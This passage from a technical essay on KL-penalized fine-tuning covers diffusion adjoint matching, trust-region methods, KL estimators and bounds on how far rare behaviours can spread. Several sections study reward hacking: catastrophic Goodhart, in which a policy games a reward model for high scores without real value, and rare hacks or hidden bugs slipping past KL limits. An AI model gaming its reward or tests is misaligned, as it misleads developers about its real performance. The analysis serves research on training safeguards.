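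Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, proved that this penalty generally gives a different distribution. The sum of the per-step costs equals the KL between the controlled and original paths from the same starting noise. The policy can change what happens after $X_0$ but not how often each $X_0$ occurs. With the reward scaled so that β is 1, the optimum is

$$p^*(X_0, X_1) = p_{\text{base}}(X_0, X_1)\,\exp\big(r(X_1) + v(X_0)\big).$$

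The extra term $v(X_0)$ is the lowest expected cost from the starting noise $X_0$, and it cancels any advantage one starting point has over another. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the resulting error the *initial value function bias*.

Suppose there are two equally likely starting points. The original model produces a good image 90% of the time from the first and 10% of the time from the second, and a good image earns 2 nats of reward. The tilted distribution would contain 88% good images. Fine-tuning with the per-step penalty raises the two rates to 98.5% and 45%, but they average only 72% because half of all samples still begin at the worse starting point. If the first starting point always gave a good image and the second always gave a bad one, the average would stay at 50%.

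Many image generators normally add no noise after the start, so the starting noise completely determines the image. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning such a generator with this objective has no effect.

*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) calculates the size of the bias when the outcomes are Gaussian and the reward falls with squared distance from a target. The bias depends on the squared correlation between the starting noise and the result. The table applies the paper's formulas to an original variance of 1 and a reward equal to minus the squared distance.

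| Squared correlation of start and result | Share of the distance to the target covered | Variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the tilted distribution) | 67% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 17% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 |

The fix is to add enough noise during fine-tuning that the result no longer depends on the starting point. A given model can be sampled with different amounts of noise and still produce the same distribution of images, because the drift changes to compensate. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues choose noise levels that make $X_0$ and $X_1$ independent, so the term $v(X_0)$ becomes a constant and drops out. They call these noise levels the *memoryless schedule*. In the common case where the model blends noise and image linearly over time $t$ from 0 to 1, the schedule is $\sigma(t) = \sqrt{2(1-t)/t}$. The noise is infinite at the start, which erases the starting point,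 and falls to zero at the end. After fine-tuning with this schedule, developers can sample with any amount of noise, including none, and still get the tilted distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that no other schedule guarantees this.

The paper's training algorithm, also called Adjoint Matching, avoids averaging over weighted paths because the variance of the weights grows exponentially with dimension. It generates images with the current model, computes the gradient of the reward with respect to each finished image, and carries that gradient backward through the original model's steps. The network then learns to match a control equal to this gradient times $\sigma(t)$, so a step with little noise gets a small target even when the gradient is large.

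### Where the change goes in later versions

*Reward Score Matching* (2026) derives the method differently and also finds that it reaches the tilted distribution only with the memoryless schedule. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers penalize KL over whole denoising paths because they can't reliably compute the probability of a finished image. With the memoryless schedule, the path penalty and the image penalty have the same optimal distribution over images. The paper's method uses this schedule with a reward learned by telling real images from generated ones. On one image model, it reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 9.38 to 2.62.

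Dandapanthula and Boffi note that the memoryless schedule is numerically unstable because its early noise is very large, so developers often use milder schedules and accept some bias. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the memoryless property but replaces the original process with one whose drift is linear, to reduce the computation needed for training.

In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) remove the noise altogether. They add the control directly to the model's velocity and penalize its size, so fine-tuning can change even a deterministic step with a finite penalty. This penalty isn't a KL divergence between paths, which would be infinite without noise, and they acknowledge that the method doesn't produce exactly the tilted distribution. They also train only the last few steps,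 where they find the control is strongest. This cuts the time per update on a four-billion-parameter model from 345 to 32 seconds.

Reaching the tilted distribution exactly can be a problem. Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, trained a generator on MNIST handwritten digits and fine-tuned it to produce brighter images. Digits differ in how much ink they use, so the policy can gain brightness by changing which digits it draws. With a uniform penalty on every step, the model reached a brightness of 0.176, but 18.0% of its images were zeros and only 3.4% were ones. The penalty worked as intended, since the tilted distribution also favors bright digits over dark ones.

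The generator determines the digit's identity early and details such as stroke brightness later. Beyler and Bach therefore raised the KL coefficient in the early steps, which is equivalent to adding a second KL penalty that covers only the first part of each path. The model then reached a brightness of 0.180 with 10.5% zeros and 9.1% ones. In a simpler test with two clusters of points, the extra penalty preserved the balance between clusters when it lasted until halfway through generation or later. When it stopped a quarter of the way through, the result was close to that of the uniform penalty, because the cluster had not yet been determined. These datasets are small, but they show that using the same coefficient at every step does not protect a feature that developers want to keep, and that a higher coefficient helps only if it covers the steps that determine that feature.

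Beyler and Bach also criticize training only the last steps as a way to keep the early ones fixed. The same network computes every step, so an update meant for late steps can also change early ones, and a training objective that excludes the early steps does nothing to prevent this.

### User messages and tool results

The prompt in a language model is like the starting noise in an image generator in that the policy responds to it but doesn't choose it. Fine-tuning therefore can't change the distribution of prompts. This suits developers, who want better answers to each prompt, not more of the easy prompts. The prompt is the only outside randomness in a single response, but longer episodes also include users' replies and tool results.

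The policy and the reference interact with the same users and tools, so the probabilities of their messages cancel in the log-ratio for a whole episode, leaving only the terms for the policy's own tokens. Messages from users and tools add no KL, and the policy can affect them only through what it writes beforehand.

This breaks an assumption of path-integral control. Todorov's framework requires that the noise and the control can cause the same transitions. Todorov calls this a significant limitation because it rules out disturbances the agent can't produce itself. A random tool failure is one such disturbance, and Zhang's warning about reweighting whole trajectories is about this case.

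Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the difference by comparing two similar problems. In the first, we penalize changes to the actions and leave the world's responses as they are. In the second, we infer what probably happened given that the episode went well. This conditioning multiplies each trajectory's probability by its exponentiated reward, and the trajectory includes the world's responses as well as the actions. The two problems have the same solution when each action has only one possible result. When results are random, conditioning also makes favorable results more likely, so Levine uses variational inference, an approximate method, instead of exact conditioning.

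An example shows how far apart the solutions can be. An agent chooses between two tools, which the reference uses equally often. The steady tool always leads to a reward of 0.5. The unreliable one leads to 1 with probability 0.4 and to 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.4. With β = 0.25, penalizing the actions gives

$$\frac{\pi(\text{unreliable})}{\pi(\text{steady})} = e^{(0.4-0.5)/0.25} \approx 0.67,$$

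and the agent uses the unreliable tool 40% of the time. Conditioning on success gives

$$\frac{\pi(\text{unreliable})}{\pi(\text{steady})} = \frac{0.4\,e^{4} + 0.6}{e^{2}} \approx 3.0,$$

so the agent uses it 75% of the time. The conditioned distribution also has the unreliable tool working 97% of the time, when in fact it works 40% of the time. If we put the conditioned policy into the real environment, its expected reward minus the KL penalty is 0.39. The unchanged reference scores 0.45, and the correct policy does slightly better than that.

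In the earlier example with tokens A and B, the policy was right to prefer A, because it could make the rewarded token more likely later on. Here the random event belongs to the tool. The correct calculation works backward through the episode and uses two kinds of average:

$$V(s) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}\big], \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

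The first average applies when the policy writes a token, and the second applies when a user or tool responds. For ordinary text, the second average has only one term.

### When the reference's variance collapses

So far the reference's randomness has been a fixed property of the system. When the reference is a neural network, its randomness is an estimate, which may be poor in states unlike the training data. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in simulated robots in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. They trained a reference policy to imitate expert demonstrations, then trained a second policy by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty toward the first. Both policies output a Gaussian distribution over continuous movements.

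A well-behaved reference would be uncertain in states that the experts never visited. The networks behaved in the opposite way: their variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero elsewhere. The KL between the two policies contains the term

$$\frac{(\mu_\pi - \mu_{\text{ref}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2},$$

where $\mu$ is a policy's average movement. If the averages differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 nats at a reference variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. Rudner and colleagues prove that the training gradient also grows without limit as the variance shrinks. The penalty therefore pulls hardest toward the reference in the unfamiliar states where its suggestions are least reliable.

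One experiment isolated the effect of the reference policy's variance by fixing its mean actions at a level that achieved 60% of the best performance. Among variances of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001, smaller variances produced larger KL and gradients, and the policy learned worse. Values below 0.001 could not be tested because they caused numerical overflow.

The proposed fix replaces the network with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. The penalty then keeps the policy close to the experts' behavior in states near the demonstrations and lets it explore elsewhere. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, this method reached 90% success within 100,000 interactions, while a leading alternative needed four times as many.

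In another test on the door task, every reference had the same average movements, which succeeded about 80% of the time, and differed only in its variance. The trained policy never got above about 20% success with variances from neural networks, including ensembles, but reached nearly 100% with the variance from a Gaussian process. The network variances all had a floor of about 0.01, so preventing them from reaching zero was not enough. A floor limits the size of the penalty, but the penalty still pulls the policy toward bad movements in unfamiliar states. The Gaussian process made training slower. With 15,000 data points, an epoch on one task took 47 seconds instead of 12.

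A language model can also be confidently wrong on an unfamiliar prompt, and correcting the error would then incur a large KL penalty. The robot experiments show that the penalty preserves whatever the reference is confident about, whether or not that confidence is justified, but they don't measure how often such confident errors occur in text.

### Tokens compared with Gaussian steps

The reweighting of reference paths also holds exactly for a language model's own tokens if no outside messages intervene. The complete response is the path, so the penalty covers the distribution of the output itself, whereas an image is a separate end product whose distribution can differ from the one the penalty covers.

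The comparison between a quiet step and a nearly certain token is looser. In the continuous problem, control can only move the mean of a Gaussian, and the KL grows with the square of the distance, without limit. A token policy can change the probabilities in any way, and the KL for always choosing a particular token is only the negative log of its reference probability. Moving the quiet step by one unit took 50 nats, which is the KL for always choosing a token with a reference probability of $2 \times 10^{-22}$. A reference that gives one token 99% and another 1% looks almost deterministic, but always choosing the 1% token takes only 4.6 nats.

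Language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so whether fine-tuning can move a step depends on the reward available and on β. At the β of 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit posts, a policy that always took an option the reference takes 1% of the time would incur a KL penalty of 0.14 standard deviations of reward. A reference that almost always behaves one way therefore resists change much less than a physical system with almost no noise.

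## Proved bounds: what a small KL does and does not guarantee

A limit on total KL also limits how common any behavior can become, regardless of the reward or how the optimizer reached the policy. For rare behaviors, though, the limit on frequency is much weaker than you would expect from a small KL per token.

### The limit on a single behavior

Take any yes-or-no fact about a response, such as whether it contains a certain phrase or hides a bug in some code. Suppose it holds with probability $b$ under the reference policy and $a$ under the trained policy. Then

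$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The right side is the KL between two biased coins. The inequality holds because reducing each response to a yes or a no can't increase the KL, which is the data-processing inequality for two outcomes.

*ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, proves the inequality by splitting all responses into those with the property and those without. The total KL equals the right side above, plus $a$ times the KL between the two policies' distributions over responses with the property, plus $1-a$ times the same quantity for responses without it. Neither of the last two terms can be negative, so dropping them gives the inequality.

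Both dropped terms are zero if the trained policy keeps the reference's relative odds within each group, so a policy that changes only how often the behavior occurs reaches the limit exactly. The optimal policy from the exact theory makes only this change whenever the reward depends only on that behavior.

Solving for $a$ gives the highest probability that each total KL allows:

| Reference probability | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 5 nats | 10 nats |
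|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 16% | 62% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 27% | 52% |

We can check the 41% by putting $a = 0.411$ and $b = 10^{-6}$ into the formula. The first term is 5.31 and the second is −0.31, which add up to 5 nats.

A rare behavior can become common even when the average KL per token is small. A KL of 5 nats over a 1,000-token response averages 0.005 nats per token, which looks like almost no change on a training dashboard, but it allows a behavior to go from one response in a million to two in five.

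Rarity helps so little because it enters through a logarithm. A slightly looser version of the limit makes this visible:

$$a \le \frac{D + \ln 2}{\ln(1/b)},$$

where $D$ is the total KL. Making a behavior a thousand times rarer in the reference, from one in a million to one in a billion, lowers the ceiling at 5 nats only from 41% to 27%. To keep the one-in-a-million behavior below 1%, total KL would have to stay under 0.082 nats. To keep it below one in a thousand, the limit is 0.006 nats, or six millionths of a nat per token over 1,000 tokens. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for totals of 6 and 10 nats, which allow 48% and 76%.

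The same inequality also gives the minimum KL needed for a desired change. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses it this way for math problems that a model rarely solves. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 50% takes at least 2.8 nats. A KL limit tight enough to keep every rare behavior rare would also block improvements of this kind.

Some safety guarantees use a simpler bound, Pinsker's inequality, under which a total KL of $D$ can change the probability of any event by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses a version of it to show that the fine-tuned model's rate of harmful responses exceeds the reference's by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. These bounds are easy to use but loose for rare events. At 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows a rise of ten percentage points, while the two-outcome formula limits the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior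 to 0.3%. At 2 nats or more, Pinsker's inequality allows any change in probability.

These limits apply only to the prompts used to measure the KL. *ThinkSafe* cautions that its analysis doesn't establish that preservation transfers to a different prompt distribution. Even on the same distribution, an average over prompts can hide a large change. If the policy always performs the one-in-a-million behavior on 1% of prompts and matches the reference on the rest, its average total KL is only 0.14 nats.

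If the reward is bounded, a fixed β also limits the optimal policy's total KL. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) derives the limit by comparing the optimal policy with the reference, which incurs no penalty. The optimal policy can't lose more to the penalty than it gains in reward, so if every reward lies between $-R$ and $R$, its KL is at most $2R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and β = 0.1, this is 20 nats, enough to make a one-in-a-million behavior certain. If that behavior had a reward of 1 and everything else had a reward of −1, the optimal policy would multiply the behavior's odds by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and produce it 99.8% of the time.

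### The largest divergence and the average

The difference between a small average KL and a small maximum KL also arises in research on trust regions for policy updates. Suppose we want to estimate how well a new policy would do, using a batch of responses from the old one. We can reweight each sampled token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This accounts for the new policy's choice at each state, but it still counts the states as often as the old policy reached them. The estimate is wrong to the extent that the new policy reaches different states.

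*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO, 2015) handles this error by keeping the new policy close to the old one. Its proof of improvement uses the largest KL over all states. Checking every state is impractical, so the algorithm instead limits the average KL over the states the old policy visited, which the paper calls a "heuristic approximation". In the paper's experiments, limiting the average KL worked about as well as limiting the largest.

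Later work showed that constraining the average KL does limit how much performance an update can lose. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived such a limit by applying Pinsker's inequality to TRPO's constraint. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proved a bound that multiplies the average divergence between the policies by a factor for how much the new policy's choices could matter in the worst state.

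An average can be enough here because these results concern expected reward. If rewards are bounded, a state the policy almost never reaches contributes almost nothing to expected reward, however badly the policy behaves there. But an average isn't enough for a developer who wants a model to keep refusing a rare and dangerous request, because the developer cares about the model's behavior in such a state.

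*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) proves that no function of the total KL can cap the largest per-token KL. In the paper's example, the policy reaches one state with probability $p$, and the KL is 1 nat there and zero everywhere else. The total KL is then $p$, which can be arbitrarily small, but the maximum is always 1.

### Long responses weaken the update guarantees

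Li and colleagues mainly study how the error in the reweighted estimate grows with response length $T$. In their setting, the two policies differ even before any update, because the software used to generate responses and the software used to train the model compute slightly different probabilities.

In the classical analysis, each token before position $t$ may shift the distribution of states slightly, so the shift at $t$ is proportional to $t-1$. Adding up these shifts over a response of $T$ tokens gives an error that grows as $T^2$. If δ is the largest per-token KL, the bound on this error is $T(T-1)\delta$. For 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, the bound is 1,677, while the reward in this analysis is at most 1.

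Li and colleagues give two tighter bounds. The first uses the chain rule, which limits the KL between the two distributions over the first $t-1$ tokens to at most $(t-1)\delta$. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the shift between them by a quantity proportional to $\sqrt{t-1}$, and summing over positions gives an error bound that grows as $T^{1.5}$. The second caps the KL at every position by the KL of the whole response, so it grows only as $T$. In the same example, with a whole-response KL of 0.01 nats, the two bounds are 35 and 8.2. Using measured changes in probability as well as KL lowers the second to 4.1.

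These are large reductions, but 4.1 is still above the highest possible reward, so none of the bounds guarantees improvement in the example. The preprint describes the guarantees as "non-vacuous", while Li and colleagues' 2026 ICML abstract says more cautiously that the method "reduces the vacuity" of the earlier bounds.

All the paper's bounds depend on the largest per-token KL, so its method, Trust Region Masking, discards a whole response if any token's KL exceeds a threshold. In one experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the mismatch between the two sets of software grew and the mathematics score fell under ordinary clipping, while masking with a threshold of 0.05 nats kept training stable. At that threshold, however, the $T^{1.5}$ bound for a 4,096-token response is about 2,600, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

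The theorem also assumes that the KL stays below the threshold in every state the policy can reach, but the mask checks only sampled responses. Li and colleagues treat an acceptance rate above 70% as evidence for the assumption. A violation in one response out of a million would hardly affect that rate.

### Better limits on each update

Four more methods from 2025 and 2026 change how training limits each update. Three of them respond to a weakness of clipping that *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with an example. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and clipping blocks further increases, even though only about 1% of the probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the usual band, yet 19% of the probability has moved.

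The paper's method, DPPO, measures the change in probability itself. It blocks a token's update if the new distribution at that state is already too far from the one that generated the data and the update would move the token's probability further away. The distance can be a KL or the *total variation*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of tokens. To save memory, DPPO can compare just two outcomes, the sampled token and all other tokens combined.

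Qi and colleagues tested it on 1,460 problems that the starting model could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should solve nearly all of them. DPPO did, while methods with no trust region collapsed. They traced the instability to no more than 0.5% of updates, in which training on a failed response greatly reduced the probability of a token that had been likely. Blocking only the updates that had lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more was enough to stabilize training.

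DPPO limits increases in a rare token's probability less tightly than clipping does. With a total-variation threshold of 0.15, a token's probability can rise from 0.0001 to about 0.15 before the mask blocks further increases. Under clipping with an upper ratio of 1.2, the same rise would take about 40 updates. Qi and colleagues want the looser limit because rare tokens help a model explore new solutions, but it also lets an unwanted rare behavior spread faster if training rewards it.

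*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) enforces a KL limit at each token. If the new distribution is too far from the old one, TROLL replaces it in the training objective with the closest distribution inside the limit, which is a weighted geometric average of the two. This preserves a gradient for that token, which clipping would remove. A second term pulls the network's actual output toward the replacement, because the replacement alone wouldn't stop the output from drifting. Compared with clipping, TROLL raised success rates by roughly 3–10 percentage points in mathematics and 7–18 in code. It also trained one 8-billion-parameter model to 74% on its training problems, using an algorithm that had collapsed to zero with clipping.

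DPPO and TROLL apply the same divergence limit at every position. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that early tokens need a tighter limit because they affect everything after them. Its method, CPPO, starts with DPPO's limit and relaxes it by 25% over the response. It also keeps a running average of the divergence, with more weight on early tokens. When that average exceeds a budget, CPPO tightens the limit on the next token.

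Mao and colleagues compared these rules on competition mathematics problems. The table shows each method's best average score within the same training period, for four Qwen3 models. "Base" models have had no training after pretraining.

| Update rule | 1.7B | 1.7B Base | 8B Base | 30B Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with clipping | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Masking by largest KL in the response | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
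| Masking by average KL in the response | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO did best on all four models, while masking by the largest KL, the quantity in Li and colleagues' theory, did worst on two. When Mao and colleagues kept CPPO's thresholds but assigned them to positions at random, the score fell, which supports their argument about early tokens. The accompanying bound is again too large to explain the result. With the settings for the 1.7B model and a response of 8,000 tokens, it allows an error of about 360,000 on a reward of at most 1.

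The fourth method, DRPO, comes from a June 2026 paper by Yao, Zhou and colleagues, *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*. It replaces DPPO's on-off mask with a penalty on the squared change in the sampled token's probability. As that probability moves away from its old value, the token's training signal weakens, reaches zero at the threshold, and then reverses to pull the probability back. DRPO matched or exceeded the best competing method in all six settings. Replacing its penalty with an ordinary KL or total-variation penalty gave worse results. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the gradients of those penalties, which either depend on probability ratios, and so give rare tokens too much influence, or switch abruptly.

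The paper lists a "regularization threshold" of 12.5 for the main runs, which complicates the explanation. If this is the threshold in the formula, no token could reach it, because a probability can't change by more than 1. The penalty would then change each token's training signal by at most 8%. The DPPO, CPPO and DRPO papers share an author, Xiangxin Zhou, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be.

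### Many small updates add up

All of these methods limit the distance between the updated policy and the policy that generated the latest data. None of them limits the distance from the original model, as Becker and colleagues state for TROLL. Qi and colleagues found that the limit has to be measured from the policy that generated the responses, because DPPO collapsed when they used a recomputed policy instead.

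A strict KL limit on each update can still let the policy change almost completely over several updates. Suppose a token's probability starts at one in a million, and each update is limited to a KL(new‖old) of 0.05 nats at that state. If every update raises the probability as far as the limit allows, it goes to 0.6%, 4.5%, 12%, 24%, 38%, 54%, 69%, 83% and then 94%. The KLs of the nine updates sum to 0.45 nats, but the KL of the final policy from the original is 12.7 nats at that state.

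The totals differ because KL behaves like a squared distance for small changes. If a change is split into ten equal steps, each step has about a hundredth of the original KL, so the steps add up to about a tenth of it. Cutting the limit to 0.001 nats per update, a fiftieth of the original, would raise the number of updates needed for the same change only to about 60, and reinforcement learning runs often have hundreds.

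### Unbounded reward at vanishing KL

A KL penalty toward the original model limits changes in probability, but the average reward can still rise a lot if a little probability shifts to responses with enormous rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this case. It defines the measured reward as true value plus an error and examines whether a KL penalty keeps the error from dominating.

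What a small KL guarantees depends on how quickly very large errors in the measured reward become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward target and any positive KL limit, some policy exceeds the target while staying below the limit.

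The proof constructs such a policy by making responses with rewards above a high threshold slightly more common, while keeping the relative odds within each group, above and below the threshold, unchanged. The table shows three of these policies when the probability that a reference response has a reward above $x$ is $1/x^3$, for $x \ge 1$.

| Reward threshold | Probability of exceeding it after training | Total KL | Gain in average reward |
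|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 15 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.034 nats | 1,500 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 nats | 150,000 |

Each row has a lower KL and a larger gain than the one before. If the extreme rewards come from error and true value is light-tailed, the average true value approaches the reference policy's as the KL approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, in which the policy earns a very high measured reward and stays close to the reference but provides no real benefit, *catastrophic Goodhart*. The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

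In the exact theory, the soft value here is infinite at every β, so the formula for the optimal policy has no solution. The theorem shows that these policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, reward and KL are more likely to grow together, so true value can grow too. They consider the bad outcome likely when a controller holds the KL near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues' did. The policy can then raise its measured reward without increasing the KL by making its rare hacks more extreme.

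If rewards are light-tailed, a policy cannot gain unbounded reward at vanishing KL. For example, if the probability that reward exceeds $x$ is $e^{-x}$, a policy with 0.034 nats of KL can raise its average reward by at most 0.28, compared with 1,500 in the table. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

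The optimal policy weights each response by $e^{(\text{value}+\text{error})/\beta}$, the product of a value factor and an error factor. If value and error are independent under the reference policy and the optimum exists, the optimal policy selects for true value exactly as it would if there were no error.

Light-tailed error alone doesn't guarantee a good result. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of true value but is nonzero only for responses of middling true value. The highest scores then come from middling responses with large errors, so selecting for very high scores does not improve true value.

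Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal, as were Pythia's scores for random text. The results for Starling on random text were less clear. They also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with the usual average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. Producing it 1% of the time would take about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

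These results are consistent with light-tailed error, and Kwa and colleagues conclude that catastrophic Goodhart is probably not possible with these two models. They could search only a tiny part of the possible text, and other reward models may differ. They also note that true quality fell in earlier experiments when training optimized a reward model's score too far. Light-tailed, independent errors would not cause this, so they suspect that the errors depend on quality. In that case, the KL penalty can't fully explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

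A program that marks answers as right or wrong gives a bounded reward, so the theorem about heavy tails doesn't apply to it. With rewards of 0 and 1, a total KL of $D$ can raise the average reward by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, which goes to zero as $D$ does. But at ordinary KLs, a policy can still learn to pass by using a trick that the original model almost never used.

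## What training code computes

The exact theory and the bounds both assume that training penalizes the total KL. Computing the total KL directly would require summing over every possible response, so training code estimates it from the tokens that the policy samples. The penalty's effect depends on which estimate the code uses and where the code applies it. One popular combination protects much less against rare behaviors than the theoretical objective does.

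### In the reward or in the loss

The older approach subtracts the KL from the reward. For each sampled token, the code computes the log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference, multiplies it by β, and subtracts the result from the reward as a plain number. The optimizer then makes a token more likely if a high net reward followed it. Write $\rho_t = \pi(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)$ for the probability ratio of the sampled token. On average, the penalty's contribution is β times

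$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{j\ge t}\ln\rho_j\Big)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

which is the exact gradient of the total KL. The inner sum starts at position $t$, so a token's update depends on its own log-ratio and on all the later ones. Earlier log-ratios drop out because a token can't change what came before it.

The other approach adds a KL estimate to the loss, the function that the optimizer minimizes. Standard GRPO does this, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. Automatic differentiation computes the gradient of the estimate at each sampled token but treats the sampled text as fixed, so each token's penalty depends only on that token's own probability. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) found this design in GRPO's pseudocode and in open-source libraries such as TRL,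 and showed that it generally gives the wrong gradient, partly because of the estimators and partly because it leaves out later tokens.

### Three estimators on two tokens

Most code uses one of three estimators from a blog post by John Schulman. Each needs only the ratio ρ for one sampled token:

$$k_1 = \ln\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\ln\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac1\rho - 1 + \ln\rho.$$

In the earlier example, the reference gives "No" 0.9 and "Yes" 0.1, and the trained policy gives each 0.5. The true KL is 0.51 nats. Its gradient with respect to the log-odds of "Yes" is 0.55, so minimizing the KL lowers the probability of "Yes" back toward 0.1. The table shows what each estimator gives.

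| Estimator | If "Yes" | If "No" | Average value | Average gradient, in reward | Average gradient, in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.61 | −0.59 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0 |
| k2 | 1.30 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| k3 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

An estimator of the KL can have the right average value and still give the wrong gradient. Differentiating k1 leaves only the gradient of the token's log-probability, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so with k1 in the loss, β only adds noise. The k2 estimator overstates the KL here but gives the right gradient when used in the loss.

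Programmers like k3 because its average equals the KL it estimates, it is never negative, and it usually varies less than k1. But when k3 is used as a loss term, Tang and Munos prove that its average gradient is that of KL(reference ‖ policy), not KL(policy ‖ reference).

The next table shows how much this matters for the earlier 100-token answer, in which one token earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.25. It compares the intended optimum with the point where the reward gradient balances the k3 gradient.

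| Reference probability of the rewarded token | Intended optimum | Balance point, k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00005 | 0.75 |

The intended penalty keeps a one-in-a-million token rare at this reward. With k3 in the loss, the token's probability rises to 0.75 once training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it. The reference-first KL weights each token by its reference probability, so the new token's original rarity barely affects the penalty, which comes mostly from the drop in the other tokens' probabilities.

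The same reversal protects old behaviors better. If the reference does something 1% of the time and doing it earns 1 less reward than the alternative, its rate falls to 0.02% at the intended optimum but only to 0.2% with k3 in the loss. This may be an improvement for a developer worried about losing rare but useful behaviors, but for one worried about new reward hacks, it is a serious weakness that isn't visible in the printed objective.

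Putting k3 in the reward causes a different problem. If the probability of "Yes" has risen from 0.1 to 0.9, k3 is 1.3 when the policy samples "Yes" and 5.8 when it samples "No". The penalty is therefore larger for "No", the more likely token under the reference, so it pushes the policy further from the reference.

### DeepSeek's correction

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch, so the sampled tokens come from a slightly older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects for this by multiplying k3 by $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ before differentiating. This changes the gradient even when the two policies are identical, because the ratio then equals 1 but its derivative isn't zero. Differentiating the product adds k3's reward gradient to its loss gradient, which in the two-token example gives the correct value, 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55.

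The correction also removes some very large updates. Plain k3 multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability by $1 - 1/\rho$. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 under the reference to 0.001, this factor is −499. With the correction and fresh samples, it becomes $\ln\rho$, or −6.2. The DeepSeek team argues that the large factors cause noisy updates and unstable training, but reports no ablation measuring the correction's benefit.

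### The missing later tokens

A KL penalty in the loss omits part of the total KL's gradient, even when the gradient at each token is right. The missing part comes from the effect of early tokens on which states the policy visits later. The policy may depart from the reference much more in some of those states than in others.

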